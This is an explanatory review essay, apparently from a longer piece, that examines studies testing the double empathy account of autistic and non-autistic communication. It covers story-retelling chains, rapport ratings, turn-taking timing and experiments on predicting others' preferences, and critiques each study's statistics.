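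This explanation has some appeal, because people who differ in one respect may be alike in others that matter more. But variety of this kind adds noise, which should leave the evidence inconclusive, with a Bayes factor near 1. It is hard to see how noise would produce a factor of 125 in favour of no difference. Also, if the effect of neurotype disappears as soon as participants vary as much as people normally do, that effect can't explain much of what goes wrong between autistic and non-autistic people in everyday life.

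They also raise the possibility of masking. The new participants were about nine years younger on average, and autistic people report masking less as they get older. The younger autistic participants may have worked harder to communicate with their non-autistic partners, in which case the equal scores would not reflect that extra effort. This would fit Milton's argument that autistic people do most of the adapting. Neither study measured masking, so this is a guess. If it is right, it also shows that autistic people can bridge the gap when they try, at least for a few minutes and with a short text.

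A third suggestion is that the experiment may have missed difficulties that arise in everyday conversation, which is more interactive than retelling a story. This is a reasonable criticism of diffusion chains, but it applies equally to the 2020 study, which used the same task.

The paper also considers the changes in procedure, including the new story, the shorter chains and the use of a video in place of a live reader, and concludes that none of them should have affected one kind of chain more than another. Its list omits the fact that half of the mixed chains now began with an autistic person, the one change that plausibly could have had such an effect. In 2020, the mixed chains' results depended heavily on three non-autistic first tellers.

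The simplest explanation is that the 2020 result was a fluke, or at least greatly exaggerated. With three chains of each kind, a couple of forgetful people near the start of a chain can produce a large difference. The researchers who scored the replication knew which chains were mixed and had predicted that those chains would do worse, so any bias in the scoring would probably have favoured the original finding. That makes the failure to replicate it more convincing.

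The replication also counts against a strong form of the deficit account, because autistic adults passed information to one another about as well as non-autistic adults did, except perhaps for the faster loss in the surreal story. The autistic participants had a higher average IQ (118 against 111), which might have helped them, although adding IQ to the analysis did not change the results. All the participants used speech, and few if any are likely to have had an intellectual disability, so the finding may not hold for autistic people with an intellectual disability.

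### Passing on a shape

*Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment within and between autistic and non-autistic adults* (Wilks, Foster and colleagues, 2025), from the same project, describes a chain that depended much less on language. The first person watched a video of a researcher twisting a puzzle toy made of 24 wedges into the shape of a dog. After a minute of practice, they showed the second person how to do it, and so on down the chain. The score was the percentage of wedges in the right place.

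Mixed chains again did no worse. Compared with non-autistic chains, autistic chains scored 8.7 percentage points higher (p = 0.06) and mixed chains 6.7 points higher (p = 0.14), but both differences could be due to chance. The match effect is 8.7 / 2 − 6.7, or about −2.4 points, which is slightly the opposite of what the double empathy account predicts. Telling people about the diagnoses made no reliable difference either.

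Wilks and colleagues suggest that a mismatch in neurotype may matter less when people can point and demonstrate instead of relying on words, but the mixed chains hadn't struggled with the spoken texts either. The participants were also apparently almost all the same as in the replication. There were 310 of them at the same three sites, and the autistic group had exactly the same average age. The two null results therefore come from different tasks but not from independent samples.

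Participants also rated their own performance, and the three kinds of chain did not differ in these ratings or in how closely they matched people's real scores. People overrated themselves by about 4 points more with each position down the chain. Their ratings stayed level while their scores fell, probably because they had accurately copied a dog that was already wrong. People in a chain cannot know what was lost before the information reached them, and feeling that a conversation went well is poor evidence that the information was passed on accurately.

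### Matching abstract figures

In a diffusion chain, each pair has one short exchange about each text. Figure-matching tasks give two people more time to adjust to each other. One person, the director, sees a set of abstract figures in a certain order and describes them so that the other, the matcher, can put their own set in the same order. The first description of a figure might be "the one that looks like somebody kneeling with an arm stretched out". After a few rounds, "the kneeling one" is enough. A pair is more efficient when it finishes faster and needs fewer words.

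Nadig, Seth and Sasson (2015), in *Global Similarities and Multifaceted Differences in the Production of Partner-Specific Referential Pacts*, found that autistic directors shorten their descriptions and speed up over the rounds much as other people do. The finding left open whether the partner's neurotype matters.

Geelhand, Papastamou and colleagues (2024) tested this online with 23 autistic, 23 non-autistic and 21 mixed pairs. The partners couldn't see each other and didn't know each other's neurotype. Each pair did the task once by typing and once by speaking. Both times, the non-autistic pairs finished faster than the autistic and mixed pairs.

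This is the same pattern as in the replication's rapport ratings, with the non-autistic group ahead and the other two behind. Mismatch isn't needed to explain the differences in speed, because a pair can't go faster than its slower member. If autistic people take somewhat longer over this task whoever their partner is, a mixed pair will take about as long as an autistic one. The formula for the match effect would still give a positive result, because it assumes that the two partners' contributions add up, even when one partner sets the pace for both.

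Another of their findings fits the mismatch explanation better. In mixed pairs, autistic directors used more words than non-autistic directors, whether typing or speaking. Geelhand and colleagues conclude that a mismatch leads autistic people to communicate differently even when they don't know about the mismatch and can't see their partner. The autistic directors may have sensed that their partners didn't understand their descriptions and added to them, or their partners may have asked for more.

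*Communication Efficiency in Autism is Unaffected by Neurotype Match* (2026) used a better design for isolating the effect of matching neurotypes. Each of 62 adults did the task twice, once with a partner of their own neurotype and once with a partner of the other. There were 14 autistic pairs, 14 non-autistic pairs and 30 mixed pairs. Because nearly everyone was in both a matched and a mixed pair, a person who is slow or long-winded with everybody affects both sides of the comparison, so any difference between them is mostly due to the match itself.

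All the pairs became more efficient over the rounds, and matched pairs were no more efficient than mixed ones. With so few pairs, a modest advantage could have gone unnoticed. Still, the study directly tested the researchers' prediction that matched pairs would do better, and they didn't. This may be because partners in this task create a shared vocabulary as they go. Once two people have agreed to call a figure "the kneeling one", it no longer matters whether they first saw it the same way, so a few minutes of shared history may make up for differences between them.

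Autistic people nevertheless report that communication with other autistic people is smoother and better. If that isn't because they get information across more efficiently, it may be because of how the interaction feels.

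## Rapport and timing in conversation

For *Navigating Mixed-Neurotype Dialogue*, Miller, Conner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 154 autistic adults about their conversations with friends. Respondents most often described conversations with autistic friends in terms of mutual understanding, being themselves and direct speech. With non-autistic friends, they most often mentioned misunderstandings over vague wording, figures of speech, sarcasm and tone. But people choose their friends, and they may remember the conversations that fit their expectations, so researchers pair up strangers to test whether sharing a neurotype helps.

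### First conversations between strangers

In *Outcomes of real-world social interaction for autistic adults*, Morrison, DeBrabander and colleagues (2020) had 67 autistic and 58 non-autistic adults talk to a stranger for five minutes, in 22 autistic, 23 non-autistic and 25 mixed pairs. All the participants were men, according to the same team's *Social Cognition, Social Skill, and Social Motivation Minimally Predict Social Interaction Outcomes* (2020). Nobody told them their partner's diagnosis, though it came up in six conversations.

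Afterwards, both groups rated autistic partners as more awkward, less attractive and less warm, much as viewers do after a few seconds of video. Non-autistic men were also more interested in meeting non-autistic partners again than in meeting autistic ones. Autistic men did not share this preference, so they could apparently find someone awkward and still want to see him again. They leaned towards autistic partners, although that could be chance. They also said they had told autistic partners more about themselves.

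This looks like a match effect in people's interest in each other, but only the non-autistic men's preference is statistically clear. Some of that preference may come from attitudes to autism. In *Greater Social Interest Between Autistic and Non-autistic Conversation Partners*, researchers trained the non-autistic partner in autism acceptance before the conversation. Both partners were then keener to spend time together than those in pairs without training, although the training can't have changed anyone's neurotype.

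### What observers notice

People watching a conversation can judge rapport without knowing who is autistic. In *Neurotype-Matching, but Not Being Autistic, Influences Self and Observer Ratings*, Crompton, Sharp and colleagues (2020) showed two-minute clips of conversations to 39 autistic and 39 non-autistic observers. Each observer watched one autistic, one non-autistic and one mixed pair, and rated each pair's rapport on the same 0 to 500 scale that people in the story chains used to rate their own.

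Autistic pairs averaged 364, non-autistic pairs 332 and mixed pairs 275. Matched pairs therefore averaged 348, which is 73 points above mixed pairs and a large effect. Autistic and non-autistic observers gave similar ratings, so the autistic observers could evidently tell a conversation that looked comfortable from one that didn't. But there were only nine clips, three of each kind. If one mixed pair had little to talk about, every observer who watched that clip would have marked it down.

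In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, Jones, Botha and colleagues (2023) had 102 non-autistic students rate 43 of the conversations from Morrison's study. On a scale from 1 to 8, the students rated non-autistic pairs 5.1 for smoothness, autistic pairs 4.7 and mixed pairs 4.6. Their ratings for how much they enjoyed watching were 4.8, 4.2 and 3.9, in the same order. Mixed pairs again scored lowest, but they were reliably behind only the non-autistic pairs. Autistic pairs did not get the high ratings they had received in the nine clips.

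Crompton's pairs knew each other's diagnosis when they talked, but most of Morrison's didn't. This difference may matter, since Crompton and colleagues suggest that their autistic pairs may have felt at ease because they knew from the start that they had something in common.

### Building a tower in groups of four

Foster, Ackerman and colleagues (2025), in *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults*, put 143 adults in 36 groups of four, though one group lost a member before starting. Thirteen groups were all autistic and ten were all non-autistic. Seven had one autistic person among non-autistic people, and six had one non-autistic person among autistic people. The researchers told each group its make-up but not which members were autistic. The groups chatted for three minutes and then spent five minutes building a tower from wooden blocks.

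The table shows the ratings that Foster and colleagues estimated, again out of 500.

| The other three people | Ratings by autistic participants | Ratings by non-autistic participants |
|---|---|---|
| **All of the participant's own neurotype** | 415 | 415 |
| **Two of their own, one of the other** | 390 | 418 |
| **All of the other neurotype** | 339 | 424 |

Autistic people had less rapport in groups with more non-autistic people. Non-autistic people were about equally comfortable in any group, though the researchers had predicted that they too would struggle as the odd one out.

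The match effect is (415 + 415 − 339 − 424) / 2, or about 34 points. It comes entirely from the autistic participants, since the non-autistic ones showed no preference for their own group. The effect is also uncertain, with a p-value of 0.145 and a 95% interval from about −12 to 79. This is a problem for the main conclusion, because the claim that autistic people's ratings fell more than non-autistic people's depends on the same difference. The contrast was clearer in the separate ratings of ease and enjoyment, but Foster and colleagues did not correct those results for the number of ratings they tested.

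The lowest figure, 339, depends heavily on the seven people who were the only autistic member of their group. It also comes from a model that fits a straight line to each neurotype's ratings, so the real scores may have changed less evenly.

Nobody in the autistic groups built a separate tower, but somebody did in four of the 10 non-autistic groups and six of the 13 mixed groups. Foster and colleagues counted this only after the experiment. This difference may show that autistic people cooperated well with one another, but it doesn't show a problem specific to mixed groups, because those split about as often as the non-autistic ones.

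### Does it matter whether people know?

Efthimiou, Lewis and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic status influences rapport and communicative behaviours in dyadic interactions*, studied five-minute conversations between strangers in 20 autistic, 17 non-autistic and 17 mixed pairs. Autistic people rated rapport at 360 on average, and non-autistic people at 423. The partner's neurotype made no clear difference. The estimated effect of matching neurotypes was about −5 points, with a 95% interval from −46 to 36, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

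This average conceals a large difference between pairs who knew each other's diagnosis and pairs who didn't. The next table gives approximate ratings, worked out from the differences that Efthimiou and colleagues report. (Their text attaches two of the gaps to the wrong kinds of pair, but the other figures show which is which.)

| | Autistic pairs | Mixed pairs | Non-autistic pairs | Match effect |
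|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Told the diagnoses** | 407 | 366 | 416 | 45 |
| **Not told** | 316 | 447 | 406 | −86 |

When people knew whether their partner was autistic, matched pairs got on better than mixed pairs. Crompton's and Foster's studies, in which everyone also knew, found the same. When people didn't know, mixed pairs had the highest rapport and autistic pairs had by far the lowest.

If the trouble comes from differences in how two people think, it should arise whether or not anyone mentions autism. This reversal suggests that expectations matter more than those differences. An autistic person may relax on hearing that their partner is also autistic, and may expect to be misjudged on hearing that the partner isn't. Efthimiou and colleagues suggest that knowing whether a partner is autistic spares people the effort of guessing. That could explain why autistic pairs did better when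 they knew, but not why mixed pairs did worse.

Only six of the mixed pairs were in the dark, so the figure of 447 could easily change with more pairs. Efthimiou and colleagues also attribute the change in mixed pairs to the autistic members, but the averages they cite cover all 34 people in those pairs, only 17 of whom were autistic.

### Eye contact and listening signals

If matched pairs do get on better, one reason might be that they use the same signals. While someone is speaking, a listener often nods or says "mm-hmm", which linguists call backchannelling. A non-autistic speaker may take this as a sign of interest and feel ignored without it. Two autistic people may not do it, and may not miss it. On this account, mixed pairs have trouble because the partners have different standards for normal behaviour.

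Rifai, Fletcher-Watson and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions*, using videos of people telling each other the bear story. The researchers measured how long the two people looked at each other's faces and how often the listener gave a signal.

| | Non-autistic pairs | Mixed pairs | Autistic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of time looking at each other** | 18.7% | 8.4% | 11.5% |
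| **Nods and similar signals per minute** | 7.7 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| **Spoken signals per minute** | 5.9 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| **Rapport, out of 500** | 406 | 333 | 375 |
| **Correlation of gaze with rapport** | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| **Correlation of listening signals with rapport** | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.22 |

The averages fit the account well. Autistic pairs gave the fewest listening signals, yet they reported more rapport than mixed pairs. Both partners also contributed to the drop in mixed pairs. Non-autistic listeners gave about 14 signals a minute to non-autistic speakers but only about nine to autistic ones.

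The correlations test the account more directly, because they show whether pairs who exchanged more signals also got on better, and they give it little support. Gaze correlated with rapport about as strongly in mixed pairs as in non-autistic pairs. The correlation was lower in autistic pairs, but with around 16 pairs of each kind, a gap between 0.45 and 0.21 is very weak evidence of a difference. Rifai and colleagues count the 0.45 as significant (p = 0.042), but that appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

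Later papers have cited this study as evidence that fewer listening signals go with higher rapport among autistic people. This claim is based on comparing averages between different kinds of pair. Within the autistic pairs, the correlation of −0.22 is in the same direction but could easily be due to chance.

To look for such mechanisms, Efthimiou and colleagues measured eight behaviours in their five-minute conversations, including listening signals, smiles, laughter and jerky movements. None of them explained why autistic people reported less rapport. The only clear difference was that autistic people spoke for longer at a time than non-autistic people. Their movements were no jerkier, which is further evidence against jerky movement as a general source of misunderstanding.

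### Moving in time with each other

People in conversation often lean or gesture at about the same time. *Social motor synchrony and interactive rapport in autistic, non-autistic, and mixed-neurotype dyads* (Efthimiou, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) measured this in 43 pairs, many of whom apparently also took part in the rapport study. Software tracked each person's movement by recording how much the area around them changed from one video frame to the next. The researchers correlated short stretches of the two people's movement, allowing for a delay in case one person followed the other, and averaged the results over the whole conversation.

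The researchers had expected non-autistic pairs to move together the most, because an earlier study with role-plays and debates had found this. But synchrony averaged 0.16 in all three kinds of pair, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that is coincidence, since any two people who move a lot will sometimes move at the same moment. Real pairs were only modestly more synchronised than artificial pairs made by shuffling the recordings, and the difference was smallest for the non-autistic pairs.

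Efthimiou and colleagues conclude that non-autistic people rely on synchrony for rapport more than autistic people do, but their evidence is weak. Synchrony did not reliably predict rapport in any kind of pair. The slope relating synchrony to rapport was steeper in non-autistic pairs than in autistic ones (p = 0.036), but the Bayes factor was only 1.19, which is barely any evidence for a difference.

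### How quickly people take turns

Speakers usually leave a gap of about 200 milliseconds between turns. That is too short to plan a reply after the other person stops, so listeners have to predict when a turn will end. Turn-taking therefore tests how well people predict each other, hundreds of times in a conversation. The findings of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on how autistic pairs take turns.

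Wehrle, Spaniol and colleagues (2026) found slower turn-taking in autistic pairs (*Consistently longer silent gaps in autistic speaker pairs across three conversational contexts*). Poursoroush, Buder and Jameson (2026) found that autistic pairs more often changed turns with no gap (*Turn-Taking Transitions in Conversations*).

| | Wehrle and colleagues | Poursoroush and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
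| **Language and setting** | German, face to face | English, by video call |
| **Pairs** | 9 autistic, 14 non-autistic | 10 autistic, 11 non-autistic, 13 mixed |
| **Task** | Getting acquainted, comparing shapes, discussing the task | Describing a shape for the partner to pick out |
| **Measure** | All turn changes, with overlaps as negative numbers | Only turn changes with a noticeable silence |
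| **Autistic pairs** | 512 ms | 922 ms |
| **Non-autistic pairs** | 188 ms | 912 ms |
| **Mixed pairs** | Not tested | 1,026 ms |

The two studies' averages can't be compared because Wehrle's includes overlaps and very short silences, and Poursoroush's leaves them out. Suppose a conversation has five turn changes, in which the next speaker starts 600 milliseconds after the last one stops, then 200 before, 100 after, 300 before and 800 after. Wehrle's method averages all five and gives (600 − 200 + 100 − 300 + 800) / 5 = 200 milliseconds. Poursoroush's method would leave out the two overlaps and the 100-millisecond silence, which is too short to notice, and give (600 + 800) / 2 = 700 milliseconds.

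This explains why the video-call figures are so much higher, but not why autistic and non-autistic pairs differed in one study and hardly at all in the other. The type of task doesn't explain that either. In Wehrle's study, autistic pairs averaged 663 milliseconds and non-autistic pairs 316 even when they were comparing shapes. The difference was slightly larger when they were getting acquainted, with averages of 446 and 91 milliseconds.

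The video calls seem a more likely reason. Any delay on the line adds silence before everybody's turns and makes precise timing harder, which could hide a difference of 200 or 300 milliseconds. How well the speakers can see each other may also matter. An earlier German study put an opaque screen between the speakers and found slower turns in autistic pairs only at the start of the conversation. Wehrle and colleagues suspect that non-autistic people use eye contact to time their turns and lose this advantage when they can't see each other. The samples were also small, so a few unusual pairs could have affected the results of any of these studies.

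Wehrle's result is the stronger of the two. Its model treated the pair as the unit of analysis and still estimated a difference of 204 milliseconds, with a 95% interval from 66 to 339. Poursoroush's finding of more gapless turns barely reached significance (p = 0.047), and the test treated all 3,119 turn changes as independent although they came from only 34 pairs. The effect was tiny, at 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1.

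But Wehrle and colleagues had no mixed pairs, so they can't show whether a mismatch causes trouble. Poursoroush and colleagues did have mixed pairs, so they could test this, and the silences in those pairs were about 109 milliseconds longer than in matched pairs. Milton's account predicts this, since people should find it harder to tell when an unfamiliar kind of speaker is about to finish. Nobody knew their partner's neurotype, so expectations about autism can't easily explain the difference. However, the margins of error are so narrow that the analysis probably treated each silence as independent here too, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

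Wehrle and colleagues propose that autistic people are comfortable with a slower rhythm of conversation, so long silences aren't necessarily a failure. Listeners tend to hear a pause of more than about 700 milliseconds as a sign of reluctance or trouble, and the researchers plan to test whether autistic listeners mind long pauses less. The evidence so far is mixed. The autistic pairs solved the shape puzzles about as accurately as the non-autistic pairs (90% against 93%), but they finished fewer of them (7.6 against 10.8) and reported slightly lower rapport.

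### A match effect, a preference or an advantage?

Three of the studies give rapport ratings for all four combinations of people. The table lists the person giving the rating first.

| Study | Autistic with autistic | Non-autistic with non-autistic | Autistic with non-autistic | Non-autistic with autistic | Match effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifai and colleagues, telling a story | 375 | 406 | 290 | 374 | 58 |
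| Foster and colleagues, building in groups | 415 | 415 | 339 | 424 | 34 |
| Efthimiou and colleagues, conversation | 366 | 413 | 355 | 434 | −5 |

The most consistent pattern is that autistic people give lower ratings. Averaged over both kinds of partner, they rated their interactions 57, 42 and 63 points lower than non-autistic people did. This is the equivalent of a reader effect, and we would expect it under the deficit account. But autistic people could give lower ratings without being worse company or worse at conversation. They may be more anxious with strangers, judge themselves more harshly after years of bad experiences, or feel less pressure to be polite on a questionnaire.

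Autistic people also rated time with other autistic people higher, by 85, 76 and 10 points. This preference seems fairly believable because it fits Morrison's results and what autistic people say in surveys. But it was small in the one study where many people didn't know their partner's diagnosis, so it may depend largely on knowing that the partner is autistic.

Non-autistic people showed no consistent preference for their own neurotype. They rated non-autistic company 32 points higher in the story task, but 9 and 21 points lower in the other two studies. This may not contradict Morrison's finding that non-autistic men preferred to meet non-autistic partners again, because the questions were different, and someone can enjoy five minutes with a person without wanting to meet them again. Students who know they are in a study about autism may also be generous in their ratings.

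Matched pairs may therefore have better rapport, but the effect is smaller in the larger and later studies, as it was in the story chains. When it appears, it comes mostly from autistic people being less comfortable with non-autistic partners. This asymmetry is compatible with Milton's account, since he expected the disruption to be routine for autistic people and unusual for everyone else. It is less clear that the effect comes from a difference in how the two people's minds work, because knowing the diagnosis seems to matter so much.

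### Enjoying a conversation and understanding the other person

Someone can enjoy a conversation while misreading their partner throughout. Two people who like the same films may have a pleasant five minutes without either noticing that the other is nervous. However, a person who correctly sees that their partner is bored will probably rate the conversation badly.

In Efthimiou's study, non-autistic people in mixed pairs rated their conversations 434, while their autistic partners rated the same conversations 355. The non-autistic people also rated these conversations higher than those with other non-autistic people. Autistic people gave lower ratings in general, which explains part of the gap, but it is much wider than the 47-point difference between autistic pairs and non-autistic pairs. A non-autistic person who assumed that their autistic partner had enjoyed the conversation as much as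 they had would often have been wrong.

Tests of social understanding did not predict rapport well either. Morrison's participants took tests of recognising faces, reading emotions and working out what people in short films were thinking. Autistic men scored lower on average, but their scores were only weakly related to how their conversations went. In mixed pairs, only the non-autistic partner's scores predicted any outcomes. *Individual and Relational Social Impairments in Adults With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a dissertation on the same conversations, reports that the higher non-autistic men scored, the more they enjoyed talking to autistic partners, but the more awkward those partners found them.

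The dissertation also measures accuracy directly. After each conversation, the men predicted whether their partner would want to meet them again, and the researcher compared the predictions with the partners' answers. Autistic men made a worse impression than non-autistic men but predicted the answers better, so they were apparently aware of the impression they had made.

This is hard for the deficit account to explain, because here autistic people read others more accurately in a real conversation. But they may not have been reading their particular partners. If seven out of ten people don't want to meet a man again, he can be right 70% of the time by always expecting rejection. To rule this out, researchers need to have participants make many predictions about the same person, with answers that vary, and see whether the predictions improve as participants learn how that person differs from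 them.

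## Learning to predict what another person likes

Gabriela Rosenblau, a neuroscientist at George Washington University, and her colleagues study prediction with a guessing task. The participant sees an item, such as sushi or a pair of roller skates, and guesses how much a certain teenager likes it, then sees the teenager's real rating before the next item. A participant who expects every teenager to have ordinary tastes may guess well at first, but only one who learns this particular teenager's tastes will improve.

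In June 2026, Shannon Cahalan, Rosenblau and colleagues published a study in *Nature Mental Health* in which autistic and non-autistic people each predicted what autistic and non-autistic teenagers like.

### How one answer changes the next guess

The difference between the true answer and the guess is the prediction error. The simplest learning rule corrects part of it:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × prediction error

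In symbols, E′ = E + α(F − E), where E is the old estimate, F is the true answer and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. If you guess 4 and the answer is 6, the error is +2. With a learning rate of 0.5, your new estimate is 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.

But if no item comes up twice, a better estimate for sushi is no use unless it also changes your guesses about other items. For that you need a prior, meaning something you believed before you saw any answers. One useful prior is knowing which tastes go together. Researchers measure this as the correlation r between many people's ratings of two items, and add it to the rule:

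new estimate for B = old estimate for B + α × prediction error for A × r

Suppose a reader expects any teenager to rate burgers, fries and pizza at 4 out of 6, and believes that people who like one of them usually like the others. The learning rate is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, so each error changes the remaining guesses by 40% of the size of the error. The example uses two invented teenagers, Ben and Leo.

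| | Guess | True rating | Prediction error | Change to remaining guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ben, burgers** | 4 | 6 | +2 | +0.8 |
| **Ben, fries** | 4.8 | 5 | +0.2 | +0.08 |
| **Ben, pizza** | 4.88 | 5 | +0.12 | |
| **Leo, burgers** | 4 | 6 | +2 | +0.8 |
| **Leo, fries** | 4.8 | 2 | −2.8 | −1.12 |
| **Leo, pizza** | 3.68 | 5 | +1.32 | |

The reader's guesses for Ben are off by 0.77 points on average, compared with 1.33 if the reader had guessed 4 every time. The guesses for Leo are off by 2.04, which is worse than the 1.67 from guessing 4 every time. The reader uses the same method for both, but Leo's tastes don't go together in the expected way, so each answer shifts the next guess in the wrong direction.

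A prior can also be wrong about the average. Frolichs, Rosenblau and Korn (2022), in *Incorporating social knowledge structures into computational models*, used a similar task with personality traits in place of foods. In one experiment, 29 people in Germany first described what they thought fashion models were like in general, then learned how four fashion models had rated themselves on 60 traits. The participants' stereotype was too negative, but they kept combining it with the feedback. The four women's ratings were close to those of ordinary people, and someone who ignored the feedback and relied on the general population's averages would have done better than someone using the strategy that best matched the participants' guesses.

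### From an early result to a larger study

In the version from *Neurocognitive mechanisms of social inferences in typical and autistic adolescents* (Rosenblau, Korn and colleagues, 2019), 26 non-autistic and 20 autistic adolescents lay in a brain scanner and predicted how each of three people their age rated 40 items on a scale from 1 to 10. The median error was 2.49 points in both groups, and both groups' errors shrank equally over time.

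Rosenblau and colleagues then looked for the rule that best reproduced each group's guesses. For the non-autistic group, the best-fitting rule combined average tastes, feedback and knowledge of which items go together. The rule that best fit the autistic group's guesses involved no learning and predicted other people's tastes from one's own. The researchers concluded that autistic adolescents rely only on their own preferences.

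That conclusion was doubtful even then. People who consult only their own tastes can't learn from feedback, yet the autistic adolescents' errors fell as much as everyone else's. A second analysis, which allowed for different strategies within each group, found no conclusive difference between the groups. The average tastes in the models also came from a general survey of 99 adolescents, so the models could not have shown whether the autistic participants were thinking of autistic people they knew.

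Cahalan's team addressed this by surveying autistic people's tastes first. Dolan (2026) reports in *Unpredictable preferences, not flawed learning, drive social misunderstandings in autism* that 228 non-autistic adults, 125 non-autistic adolescents and 255 autistic adolescents rated 120 foods and activities on a six-point scale of emoji faces. The autistic adolescents gave higher ratings to candy and art supplies and lower ones to vegetables and fitness equipment. Their ratings also varied more from person to person than those in either of the other groups.

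In the next two experiments, each participant learned about teenagers from one group only, without knowing whether they were autistic.

| Readers | Target teenagers | Number of readers | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-autistic adults** | Non-autistic | 98 | Smaller |
| **Non-autistic adults** | Autistic | 93 | Larger |
| **Autistic adolescents** | Non-autistic | 83 | Smaller |
| **Autistic adolescents** | Autistic | 119 | Larger |

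The researchers had expected autistic adolescents to be best at predicting what other autistic adolescents like. Instead, both autistic and non-autistic participants found autistic adolescents harder to predict. This is called a target effect because the difficulty depends on the person being predicted.

The two groups also learned in much the same way. Both improved with feedback and used detailed knowledge of which items go together, rather than treating all fast food or all sports as one category. Each group drew on the typical tastes of its own neurotype when guessing. The larger study therefore did not support the earlier finding that autistic adolescents consult only their own tastes.

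*Predicting emotional valence in autism*, a preregistered study of 44 adults, also found that autistic and comparison participants learned uncertain associations about equally well, although the sample may have been too small to reveal a subtle difference. The result is relevant to theories of *predictive processing*, which hold that the brain constantly forms expectations and corrects them, because some researchers have proposed that this process works differently in autism.

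Some evidence still suggests difficulty on the reader's side. Autistic adolescents who reported more autistic traits adjusted their guesses more slowly, and those who reported more rigid behaviour made larger errors. These results fit a weak version of the deficit account, but they may also reflect the demands of the task, which a few autistic participants couldn't finish. Comparing the overall accuracy of the two groups of readers can't show whether autistic readers have more difficulty, because one group was made up of adults and the other of teenagers.

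### Why were the autistic teenagers harder to predict?

Before getting any feedback, someone who knows only which group a person belongs to can do little better than guess the group's average. How well this works depends on how much people in the group differ. Suppose four people in one group rate sushi 3, 4, 4 and 5, and four in another rate it 1, 3, 6 and 6, so both groups average 4. Guessing 4 for everyone misses by an average of half a point in the first group and two points in the second, even though 4 is the exact average of both.

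Cahalan and Rosenblau favour this explanation, and the autistic readers' results support it. Non-autistic adults may have had trouble with autistic teenagers partly because they expected non-autistic tastes, as the reader did with Leo. But autistic readers started from autistic tastes, the more suitable prior, and still did worse with autistic teenagers, which a misleading prior can't easily explain.

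Autistic adolescents' ratings tended to follow simple categories, so a teenager who loved one fast food usually gave other fast foods similar ratings. This should make their ratings easier to predict after the first few answers. The adults' errors with autistic teenagers were larger at first and then steadily fell. Adults who noticed the categories might have learned even faster, so part of the difficulty may come from how people use the feedback.

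A target effect could also come from just a few unusual teenagers, because tasks like this usually have readers learn about only a few profiles (three in Rosenblau's earlier study). The survey of 255 autistic adolescents is therefore better evidence than the prediction errors that autistic tastes vary.

Variation also limits how far you can use yourself as a guide. If you and another person are both random members of a large group, guessing that they share your rating gives, on average, twice the squared error of guessing the group's average. With the spread of the second sushi group, the average squared error is 9 instead of 4.5. Your taste and theirs can both be far from the average, in opposite directions. When Frolichs and colleagues compared models of their participants' guesses, those that started from people's views of themselves also did slightly worse than those that started from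 the average student.

The preference study can't fully separate the effects of resemblance and familiarity, because if autistic participants partly projected their own tastes onto others, they would appear as a group to start from typical autistic tastes.

### Support or contradiction?

The researchers and their university interpreted the result in opposite ways. In the abstract of their preprint, *Rethinking the double empathy problem*, the researchers describe it as "contradicting the Double Empathy Problem with respect to social learning". George Washington University's press release, *GW Study Provides New Insights into How Autistic and Non-Autistic People Learn* (2026), presents it as new evidence for the same idea. The published paper kept only the second half of the preprint's title, dropping the phrase "double empathy problem".

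In the preprint, the double empathy problem means that people predict the other group less accurately than their own. This held for non-autistic adults but not for autistic adolescents. The university defined the problem as a barrier that comes from different ways of interpreting the social world, not from a lack of empathy in autistic people. Autistic people learn about others in much the same way as non-autistic people do, which counts in the theory's favour under that definition.

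The preprint's interpretation is closer to what the experiments tested. Similar learning in both groups is evidence against a strong deficit account, but it isn't evidence of a mismatch between reader and target. The errors could occur because autistic teenagers are harder for everybody to predict, including other autistic teenagers.

A match effect can exist even when autistic and non-autistic readers both predict the same group best. Suppose non-autistic readers are off by 1.0 point with non-autistic teenagers and 1.4 with autistic ones, while autistic readers are off by 1.2 and 1.3. The match effect is the errors across groups minus the errors within them, divided by two: (1.4 + 1.2 − 1.0 − 1.3) / 2 = 0.15. Autistic teenagers are harder for both groups to predict, but the gap is smaller for autistic readers. If it were larger for them than for non-autistic readers, the match effect would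 be negative. The direction of the errors in this task therefore rules out autistic readers being better at predicting autistic people than non-autistic people, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from mismatch.

The result also supports one of Milton's observations, that non-autistic people are less accurate about autistic people, but the study casts doubt on his explanation for it. Predicting which foods and hobbies someone likes is only a small part of understanding them, though, and a participant could treat the task as a number puzzle without thinking about the teenager's mind.

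### Placing a person among the minds one has met

Conway, Catmur and Bird (2019), in *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds*, offer a broader theory of how people use what they know about others. They distinguish minds from mental states, such as beliefs and feelings. The mental states a person is likely to have depend on what kind of mind they have. In the Sally-Anne test, for example, a very suspicious Sally may well think that Anne has taken her marble and look in Anne's box first. Someone who knows this about Sally will predict her behavior better than someone who gives the standard answer, that she will look where she left the marble.

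Conway and colleagues propose that people represent minds as points in a "mind-space". Each dimension is a way in which minds differ, such as suspiciousness, forgetfulness or intelligence. To predict what someone will think, people estimate where that person lies on these dimensions, then work out what a mind of that kind would think in the situation. When they know nothing about the person, they assume someone near the centre, the average of the minds they have met. The space also includes knowledge of which traits go together, so learning that someone is suspicious may change how aggressive people expect them to be. In the preference task, average tastes similarly provide the starting guess, and correlations between items are used to update it as the person's preferences become known.

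The theory grew out of research on faces. People tend to recognise faces of their own ethnicity better, apparently because they have learned to notice the differences that help tell apart the faces they usually see. More experience with another ethnicity makes them better at recognising those faces, but slightly worse at recognising faces of their own. Conway and colleagues expect that experience with a different kind of mind will likewise make people better at understanding such minds, but slightly worse at understanding minds like their own.

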